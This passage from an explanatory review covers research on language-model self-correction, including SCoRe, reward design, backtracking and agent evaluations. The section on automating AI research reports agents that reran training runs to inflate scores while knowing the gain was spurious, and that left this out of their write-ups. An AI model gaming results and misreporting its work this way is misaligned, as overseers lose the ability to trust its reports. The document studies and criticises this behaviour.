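A more direct approach is to show an existing model examples of corrections. Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues tried this with Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash on competition mathematics in *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (2024). The model answered each problem, was told that there might be an error, and answered again.

In one version, the researchers trained the model on cases where it had turned a wrong answer into a right one. In another, they paired its wrong answers with right answers from its other attempts at the same problems. They also tried adding pairs in which both answers were right, so that the model would learn when to leave an answer alone. The last row of the table shows their own method, SCoRe. The last two columns are shares of all problems.

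| Training | First attempt | Second attempt | Wrong made right | Right made wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 52.6% | 41.4% | 4.6% | 15.8% |
| Successful corrections | 55.4% | 41.2% | 5.4% | 19.6% |
| Successful corrections and right pairs | 53.6% | 54.0% | 2.6% | 2.2% |
| Wrong answers paired with right ones | 52.4% | 54.2% | 5.4% | 3.6% |
| The same pairs and right pairs | 55.0% | 55.0% | 0% | 0% |
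| SCoRe | 60.0% | 64.4% | 5.8% | 1.4% |

After training by imitation, the model's second attempt was never more than 1.8 points better than its first. One reason is *behaviour collapse*, in which the model learns to repeat its first answer with little or no change. The other is *distribution shift*. The training examples contain mistakes the model made before training, but afterwards it makes different ones. As training went on, the model became better at correcting a fixed set of old answers and worse at correcting its new ones.

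Programming tests with Gemini 1.0 Pro show that repairing a fixed set of mistakes can be a misleading measure of self-correction. The model trained on pairs of wrong and right answers repaired 59.8% of a fixed set of faulty programs written by another model, almost as many as SCoRe's 60.6%. When each model reviewed its own programs, the pair-trained model scored 1.8 points lower on its second attempt than on its first, while SCoRe scored 12.2 points higher.

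Reinforcement learning avoids distribution shift because the model trains on the mistakes it currently makes. But when the researchers simply rewarded correct second answers, the model's behaviour collapsed again. A model can earn full reward on the training problems by getting the first answer right and repeating it.

SCoRe works against this in two stages. The first stage rewards right second answers and penalises the model if its first answers drift away from those of the original model. The model can't gain much by improving its first answers, so it has to learn to improve on them. The second stage rewards both attempts and adds a bonus for progress. If r₁ and r₂ are 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, the reward is

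r₁ + r₂ + α(r₂ − r₁)

minus a penalty for drifting too far from the original model. Suppose α is 2. Two right answers then earn 2, a wrong answer followed by a right one earns 3, and a right answer followed by a wrong one costs 1. Taken literally, the formula pays the model most for getting the first answer wrong on purpose. It evidently didn't learn to do that, since its first attempts were right 60.0% of the time with or without the bonus.

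Kumar and colleagues report that SCoRe improved self-correction in mathematics by 15.6 points. Before training, the model's accuracy fell by 11.2 points from its first attempt to its second, and after training it rose by 4.4. Of the 15.6 points, 14.4 come from changing fewer right answers to wrong ones and only 1.2 from fixing more wrong answers. The original 11.2-point drop was also unusually large. With prompts in the style of *Self-Refine*, the untrained model lost only 1.0 point on its second attempt. Measured against that result, SCoRe's improvement is 5.4 points, split about equally between fixing more wrong answers and spoiling fewer right ones.

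Still, a model that had only become reluctant to change its answers would correct fewer wrong ones. The SCoRe-trained model corrected 14.5% of its wrong first answers, up from about 10%, and changed 2% of its right ones to wrong ones, down from 30%. So it probably learned to tell right answers from wrong ones somewhat better, although it left most wrong answers uncorrected.

The programming results are better evidence of correction because first attempts became slightly worse after training. On HumanEval's 164 problems, second attempts fixed 13 programs before training and 25 after. Revision with SCoRe also improved accuracy more than independent attempts did for the same number of solutions, which many earlier methods had failed to achieve. With 32 solutions per mathematics problem, voting over independent attempts raised accuracy by 7.4 points, while voting over 16 attempts, each with one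 revision, raised it by 10.5.

### Rewarding only the final answer

Most reasoning models learn to correct themselves without a separate second attempt. *How Much Backtracking is Enough?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses a typical reward, which gives 0.9 points for a right answer and 0.1 for putting the reasoning and the answer in the required places. A correction increases the reward only if it changes the result.

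In a common version of the method, the model writes several responses to each problem and the training algorithm compares their rewards. Each response gets a score, called its *advantage*:

advantage = (reward − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

The algorithm then makes every token in a response more likely if the response's advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model writes eight responses to the pencil problem, with a reward of 1 for the right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Four contain no slip, three write 96 and answer 48, and one writes 96, then "Wait", and reaches 43. The average reward is 0.625 and the standard deviation is 0.48, so right responses have an advantage of about +0.77 and wrong ones about −1.29.

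The 96 appears in three wrong responses and one right one. Its scores add up to about −3.1, so training makes it less likely. The "Wait" after it scores +0.77, so training makes it more likely. Fewer mistakes and more corrections can both raise accuracy, so a rise in accuracy doesn't show which contributed more. If one of the right responses had needlessly doubted 144, that doubt would also have scored +0.77. This may be one reason reasoning models so often recheck steps they already got right.

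The reward can also discourage checking. Developers usually limit the length of responses during training to save money, and a response that reaches the limit without an answer gets no reward. Zavidnyi, Kovrigin and colleagues (2026), in *Budget Internalization*, trained the small model Qwen3.5-4B with a limit of about 4,000 tokens. On AIME problems, the trained model scored 34.8 points higher than the original under the same limit, but 30.2 points lower when both could write 64,000 tokens. At the higher limit, its responses averaged about 5,000 tokens, compared with 27,000 for the original.

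The loss was much smaller after training on easy problems, where fewer responses reached the length limit. It largely disappeared when the researchers made the model answer at the limit instead of giving it no reward, but most of the gain disappeared too. A model trained this way may therefore check its work less because long checks went unrewarded during training, regardless of how well it can detect errors.

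### What a model needs beforehand

Reinforcement learning can only strengthen something that a model already does at least occasionally. Gandhi and colleagues used this to explain why it helps some models far more than others. They trained two small models, Qwen-2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, in the same way on Countdown, a puzzle about combining numbers to reach a target. Given 25, 30, 3 and 4 and a target of 32, one solution is (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Both models started with low scores, but Qwen finished at about 60% and Llama at about 30%.

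Before training, Qwen already checked its work and backtracked in some of its responses, while Llama rarely did. To test whether this caused the difference in their results after reinforcement learning, the researchers first trained Llama on a few examples of such behaviour written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet. After the same reinforcement learning, Llama matched or exceeded Qwen. Examples that ended in wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Examples of the same length filled with placeholder tokens didn't help, so the benefit didn't come just from writing more.

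The researchers also selected web mathematics that contained checking, backtracking and two kinds of planning, rewrote it as questions with worked reasoning, and trained Llama on the result. This too brought Llama up to Qwen's level, but training on similar text without those behaviours did not.

Failed attempts are easy to detect in Countdown, because a model only has to compare its total with the target. The experiment is therefore good evidence that a model needs some tendency to abandon a failed attempt, but weaker evidence about whether it would notice a plausible mistake such as 96. As training continued, Qwen also wrote explicit checks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" less often, and later it tried one combination after another without comment.

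Cai and colleagues asked how much backtracking such examples should contain. They used search programs to write solutions with a chosen number of wrong turns, trained a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on them, and then applied reinforcement learning. Arc 1D, the first task in the table, requires finding the rule that transforms one row of numbers into another.

| Task | Accuracy before training | Accuracy with no backtracks shown | Best number of backtracks | Accuracy with that number |
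|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arc 1D | 1.8% | 90.8% | 0 | 90.8% |
| Countdown | 0.4% | 38.9% | 1 | 69.7% |
| Sudoku | 0% | 14.4% | 5 | 28.9% |

Cai and colleagues conclude that harder problems need examples with more backtracking. This is plausible for tasks with many possible moves, but the evidence comes from three tasks and one small model. More backtracking didn't always help, since training on Sudoku broke down with both one and ten backtracks.

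They agree with Gandhi and colleagues that it matters little whether the examples reach the right answer. But the reasoning has to be about the problem it is paired with. When they paired each solution with a different problem, accuracy after reinforcement learning was zero. They also found that a model's own short solutions, which contained almost no backtracking, improved later training on six of eight tasks, all except Countdown and Sudoku, the two that depend most on search.

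### A proof about dead ends

Wei and Kim (2026), in *Provable Benefits of RLVR over SFT for Reasoning Models*, proved in a simplified setting that models learn backtracking poorly from perfect solutions. They treat reasoning as finding a path through a network. From a starting point, the path reaches a fork with W branches. Each branch has K stages in a row and ends in a leaf, and one of the leaves is the target. L parallel links connect the two ends of each stage. The model chooses its next link based only on the last link it took and its direction of travel, so it can't know which branch is right and must be able to leave a wrong one.

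A model that imitates shortest paths learns to keep going forward. It never sees a dead end during training, so on the way back it still chooses at random among the available links. Suppose each stage has five links. Five of the six links available at the far end of a stage lead back through it, and one of the six at the near end leads further back. The probability of backing out of a stage is therefore 5/6 × 1/6, or about 14%. If the model turns round, it goes forward to the dead end again. It backs out of three stages in one go only about once in 370 tries, and each further stage makes this about seven times less likely.

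Reinforcement learning rewards the model for reaching the target and subtracts a penalty for the length of the path. Wandering back and forth in a wrong branch increases the penalty, so the model learns to keep retreating once it has turned back. Wei and Kim prove that this model's expected search time is proportional to W × K. For the imitating model, they give a time on the order of W × Lᴷ, which grows exponentially with the length of a branch.

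The difference comes from the examples, not from imitation itself. A third model that imitated the reinforcement-trained model's paths, including its retreats, became just as efficient. This fits the experiment with retracted mistakes and is compatible with the failure of imitation in SCoRe, where the examples were old mistakes with right answers attached rather than the results of an efficient search by the model.

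The proof covers a very simple form of interruption and repair, in a network where dead ends are unmistakable. A real chain of thought is often harder to correct because a wrong branch looks like a right one.

### Adding "Wait" by hand

If a model already has some ability to correct itself, a simple prompt might be enough to bring it out. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) first trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,000 questions with reasoning written by a Gemini model. Only 53.6% of the Gemini model's answers were correct. The training took 26 minutes on 16 processors and raised the Qwen model's score on AIME 2024 from 26.7% to 50.0%. After training, whenever the model was about to end its reasoning, the researchers replaced the ending with "Wait".

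In one example, the model counted two r's in "raspberry", but after "Wait" was added, it reread the question, counted again and found three. On AIME 2024, the method raised the score to 56.7%, a net gain of only two problems out of 30. The gain is net because this test, unlike the benchmark in which Tsui added "Wait" only after errors, included right answers that the model could have changed to wrong ones.

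Muennighoff and colleagues think the model learned to reason from its original training text and the 1,000 examples only activated that ability. Ye and colleagues found that light retraining wasn't enough to teach self-correction, but their models had never read a correction, whereas Qwen's original training text probably contained some. The small Qwen model supports this explanation because it backtracked before any training on Countdown.

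The choice of word hardly mattered. After two interventions, the model scored 53.3% on AIME with "Wait" and 50.0% with "Hmm", "Alternatively" or no word, a difference of one problem. The gains levelled off after about six interventions, and blocking the end of its reasoning too many times could send the model into a loop.

Wu (2025), in *It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling*, found that adding more "Waits" could reverse earlier gains. The s1 model's score rose after the fourth "Wait" and fell after the fifth. In one example, a model first said that 9.11 is larger than 9.8, corrected itself after one "Wait", and returned to the wrong answer after the next. Across four other models, the first "Wait" left 70–99% of answers unchanged. Wu argues that improvement isn't guaranteed unless someone who knows the answer can say when to stop.

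The method also failed on the model that Zavidnyi and colleagues had trained with a 4,000-token limit. When they added "Wait" up to four times, the model wrote about 2,600 more tokens on average, but its AIME score with a 64,000-token limit didn't change. Stopping too soon therefore doesn't fully explain the model's loss of accuracy.

### Rewarding accurate self-assessment

A model trained only on final answers can reach the right answer through faulty reasoning, and it gets no reward for detecting its own errors. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *DeepSeekMath-V2*, report that models trained this way often accept proofs with obvious flaws. When they asked their own proof-writing model to write and assess a proof in one response, it tended to rate the proof as correct even when a separate verifier easily found faults.

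They therefore made the assessment part of the reward. Mathematicians scored a set of proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound apart from minor errors or omitted details) or 0 (fatally flawed), and the researchers trained a verifier to predict these scores. A verifier could still earn full reward by giving a bad proof the right score and inventing its faults. To prevent this, they also trained a model to perform *meta-verification*, which judges whether the reported faults exist and justify the score.

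The proof-writing model then had to produce a proof and an assessment of it. If s is the verifier's score for the proof, s′ is the score the model gives itself, and m is the meta-verification score for its assessment, the reward for a response in the required format is

0.76 × s + 0.24 × (1 − |s′ − s|) × m

A model that writes a worthless proof gets no reward if it rates the proof as perfect, and up to 0.24 if it accurately explains why the proof fails. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment gets a reward of 1, so the best strategy is to find and fix the faults before finishing. Unlike a reward for final answers, this one also rewards the model for detecting faults and reporting them truthfully, even when it fails to fix them.

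Shao and colleagues tested the model by having it revise its proofs of 31 olympiad problems until it gave itself a perfect score or reached the revision limit. The average quality of the proofs rose substantially as they allowed more revisions. The proofs that the model rated highest were also much better than its average proof, so its ratings were informative about quality. However, the researchers measured quality with their own verifier, and the model had started as a copy of an earlier verifier, so the two could have missed the same faults.

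Human experts judged the proofs for recent competitions. The model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad and scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam competition, where the best human score was 90. It used a very large search, which started with 64 proofs of each problem and 64 assessments of each proof, and repeated the process for up to 16 rounds. When it didn't fully solve a problem, it typically still identified the real faults in its proof, which better first attempts can't explain. But the model makes these assessments after it has finished a proof, so they don't show how well it would notice a fault while writing.

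Training a model to judge its own answers can improve its first attempts. In *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026), a model trained only to judge whether its answers were correct also became better at solving problems, and adding this training to ordinary reinforcement learning helped further. Higher accuracy after such training therefore doesn't show whether the model catches more of its mistakes or makes fewer.

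Researchers can measure detection separately by comparing how often a model objects to the same correct and incorrect steps before and after training. When Kou and colleagues did this, they found that OLMo-3's "wait" was a better sign of error after training. But they had planted the errors, and SCoRe's programming test shows that skill with errors from other sources may not carry over to errors the model makes itself.

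## How current models check their work on long tasks

The strongest models of late 2026 can work for hours as *agents*. An agent is a language model with a program that lets it search the web, run code and read the results before it continues. Evaluators usually judge an agent's finished work, so they learn less about individual mistakes than researchers who plant an error in a chain of thought. Evaluators have found that agents now solve difficult problems very reliably when there is a definite answer, but often misjudge their own work when the task is open-ended.

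### Proofs that a program checks

The proof language Lean comes with a program that checks every step of a proof. If a model wrote the equivalent of 144 − 58 = 96, the checker would reject it. The model then only has to repair the error, and it can keep trying because a false step never passes.

Checking each step helps most with long proofs. A model that got 99.99% of its steps right would write a flawless proof of 100,000 steps only about once in 22,000 attempts. With a checker, it would need to retry only about ten steps.

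Linford (2026) reports in *Anthropic opens Fable 5.2 as checkable proof reshapes trust* that Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 built a machine-checkable proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. The theorem is that no three positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2.

A checker confirms that a proof establishes the formal statement, but people must still judge whether that statement means what they intended. Linford (2026) reports in *OpenAI's Yang-Mills proof makes checking the scarce work* that OpenAI appointed physicists to examine the Lean version of its AI-made proof about Yang–Mills theory, which underlies the physics of nuclear forces. The physicists affirmed the Lean version while the 1,147-page written proof was still unreleased.

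These proofs show how much models can achieve when a reliable program detects their errors. They are weak evidence of intrinsic self-correction, because a model that never noticed a mistake by itself could still finish a proof this way.

### Physics problems without a checker

Agents also do well on some problems where they get no feedback on whether they are right. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) contains 50 unpublished problems collected from experts in theoretical physics. Most would take a world expert about a day or less. Many adapt a published calculation to a new case, such as moving a black hole problem from five dimensions to four. The researchers asked for numerical answers that an agent couldn't guess, and graded only those answers.

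The agents could run code in both versions of the test but could search the web in only one. The last column of the table shows each agent's total output divided by the number of problems.

| Model | Solved with web search | Solved without web search | Output tokens per problem, with web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 49 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 18,000 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 46 of 50 | 46 of 50 | 143,000 |
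| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 34 of 50 | 31 of 50 | 115,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 27 of 50 | 25 of 50 | 460,000 |
| GLM 5.3 | 21 of 50 | 26 of 50 | 194,000 |

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was the most accurate and wrote by far the least, so writing out more checks can't explain its lead. It may make fewer mistakes in the first place, or check its work more efficiently. Each agent attempted each problem only once per version, so differences of a few problems could be due to chance.

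Astra's score was lower at first because the researchers marked it wrong on several problems where its answer differed from the expert's. When they consulted the experts, they found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones. Astra had been solving the problems, not reviewing the experts' solutions, so this shows accurate calculation rather than an ability to find errors in finished work.

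We can learn more about checking from the failures. GLM 5.3 made a sign error early in a set of linked problems and carried it through the rest, as happened with the 96 in the pencil problem. That error largely explains why the model did worse with web search than without it.

Other agents trusted a source too much. With web search, Opus 5.5 found a relevant paper and used the paper's starting data instead of the data in the problem, a mistake it didn't make without the web. Gemini and GLM took formulas for five dimensions from a paper and applied them to the four-dimensional problem. To catch these mistakes, the agents needed to compare their work with the question again, because checking the arithmetic would not have shown that they were solving the wrong problem.

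Astra also made mistakes that resemble false alarms. Without web search, it rejected two solvable problems as impossible.

### Rerunning an experiment until the score rises

Research on AI itself is harder to check, because an experiment can give a misleadingly good result by chance. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which the research group Epoch AI asked GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 to invent a method for further training a language model. Each had 3,000 hours of processor time, and the method had to beat a strong existing one. Epoch then compared the results with those of a method people had recently invented, which neither model had seen. In that method, a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes.

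Neither model's method came close to the human method's gain. Sol's achieved 35% of it on a generous reading, but made training much slower. When the researchers compared scores after equal training time and counted only the legitimate part of Sol's method, the figure fell to 15%. Fable 5's method didn't improve performance.

Both models nevertheless reported inflated results. When they failed to make progress, they repeated nearly identical training runs and benefited from random variation. Suppose a method has no effect and scores vary by chance between runs, with a standard deviation of one point. The best of ten runs will score about 1.5 points above the true average, so reporting only that run makes the method look like an improvement.

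According to Owen and Bye, transcripts of the models' reasoning show that both knew the reruns would falsely raise their scores. Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model in training). Its write-up mentioned the reruns only briefly and only for some measures, and Sol's write-up left them out. The write-ups also described the new mechanisms at length, although these had little effect. They barely acknowledged the existing methods that the models had drawn on, according to their reasoning.

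These models detected that something was wrong but failed at the other three parts of self-monitoring, which are stopping, repairing the problem and reporting it properly. Owen and Bye leave open whether this was deliberate cheating, confusion or incoherent behaviour. In any case, better error detection alone wouldn't have fixed it. The models' write-ups also revealed less than their reasoning, as in Young's study, where models left hints out of their final answers.

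Newer models did better, but the human method was probably in their training data. Owen and Bye report that GPT-6 Astra got the highest score by partly reconstructing that method, without mentioning where the idea came from. Claude Fable 5.1 began to implement the method but abandoned it after several experiments gave negative results. The method was known to work, so the fault was more likely in the implementation, although abandoning an approach after failed experiments is usually a sign of good judgment.

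AI agents can do research well when the target is easy to measure and someone checks the result in other ways. Anthropic reports a study on its Alignment Science Blog in which agents looked for training methods to reduce problems such as deception. Their best method outperformed ideas from experienced researchers on safety benchmarks. It also worked on a model 4.5 times as large, and the trained model remained safer in a separate test with longer conversations. A method that succeeded by luck would probably not pass all these tests.

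### Work without a single right answer

Many ordinary tasks have no score for an agent to improve. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) gave models tasks that Epoch's staff regularly do, such as designing graphics and planning research, and judged the results by the same standards as human work (*We tried to automate Epoch*). The October round covered six models and 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). The top-scoring models, Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. Epoch would have rejected or revised the work on every task.

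The average doesn't mean that the models could do 65% of the job, because some requirements are much easier than others. Hong and colleagues also excluded a simple chart-making task from the average because Fable 5.1 usually did it acceptably in one try. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as coding and data analysis, than on work that called for judgment. When Fable 5.1 designed a graphic, it had many examples of Epoch's style to follow but produced a chart cluttered with too much information. An Epoch designer given the same task drew a clean, simple one.

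In one task, GPT-6 Astra ran a small experiment on other models but gave them too few tokens to finish, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. Astra noticed the missing answers but not that its token limit had caused them, and it presented them as a key finding about what the models could do. Rerunning a few of the failed cases with a larger limit would have tested its explanation.

A second round in November tested six models, including the newer Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met Epoch's standard for employees, not even the two that top Epoch's index of benchmark results. Fable 5.2 had set a record of 174 on that index (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*).

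Agents also have trouble knowing when to stop. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes two case studies in which agents worked on the questions behind unpublished papers. The agents handled the engineering but lacked the judgment to tell when they had adequately solved a problem, and the papers' authors rejected the results. In physics, a good researcher who finds a problem too hard often switches to a simpler one that is still interesting. Chandra and colleagues write that, in their experience, current agents are poor at this. They couldn't quantify the weakness, and they note that other researchers may have had different experiences.

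The remaining faults are becoming harder to describe. After early access to Fable 5.2, Mollick (2026) wrote in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that its weaknesses were no longer mainly simple errors or invented facts. This is one user's impression, but it fits the pattern in Epoch's tests.

### Outside feedback and clear goals

Outside feedback doesn't fully explain which tasks agents do well. The physics agents got no feedback on whether their answers were right, yet the best of them solved nearly every problem. The agents trying to invent a training method could measure their progress throughout and still failed.

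The feedback models get on their work varies in quality. Lean rejects a false proof however often a model submits it, so retrying is harmless. When a score is noisy, retrying can raise it even if the work hasn't improved. To use such a score properly, a model has to doubt a good result, which is harder than responding to a rejection.

Clear goals seem to help too. An agent can solve a physics problem with one numerical answer by two methods and compare the results, but a cluttered graphic contains no contradiction to find. The studies don't measure the effects of clear goals and feedback separately, though. They used different models, and inventing a training method requires new ideas as well as good checking. A better test would give the same agent the same task with and without feedback.

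### Separating the model from its tools

An agent may correct a mistake with little help from its chain of thought. It might notice the mistake while reasoning, but it might also react to a program crash, a source that contradicts it, or another agent's objection. Long tasks give it many chances to catch mistakes in these ways. In *FrontierPhysics* (2026), which tests models on complete physics research projects, GPT-6 Astra at its highest setting used its tools an average of 194 times per run and worked for 1.73 hours.

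Success rates count tasks a model got right the first time together with tasks where it corrected a mistake, whatever prompted the correction. In simulations on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, OpenAI found that GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of tasks at about 40 minutes each, while GPT-5.6 Sol completed 65.7% at about 75 minutes each. Astra might have made fewer mistakes, recovered from them faster, or worked faster overall. To tell these apart, evaluators would have to count the mistakes in each run and record whether the model corrected each one, what prompted the correction, and whether the model reported the mistake.

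Removing tools would help show what the model can do alone. TheoPhysEval did this only in part, since the agents without web search could still run code. If Astra wrote a script that contradicted its algebra and then fixed the algebra, the evidence of an error came from the script, but Astra had chosen to run the check and had to decide which result was wrong.
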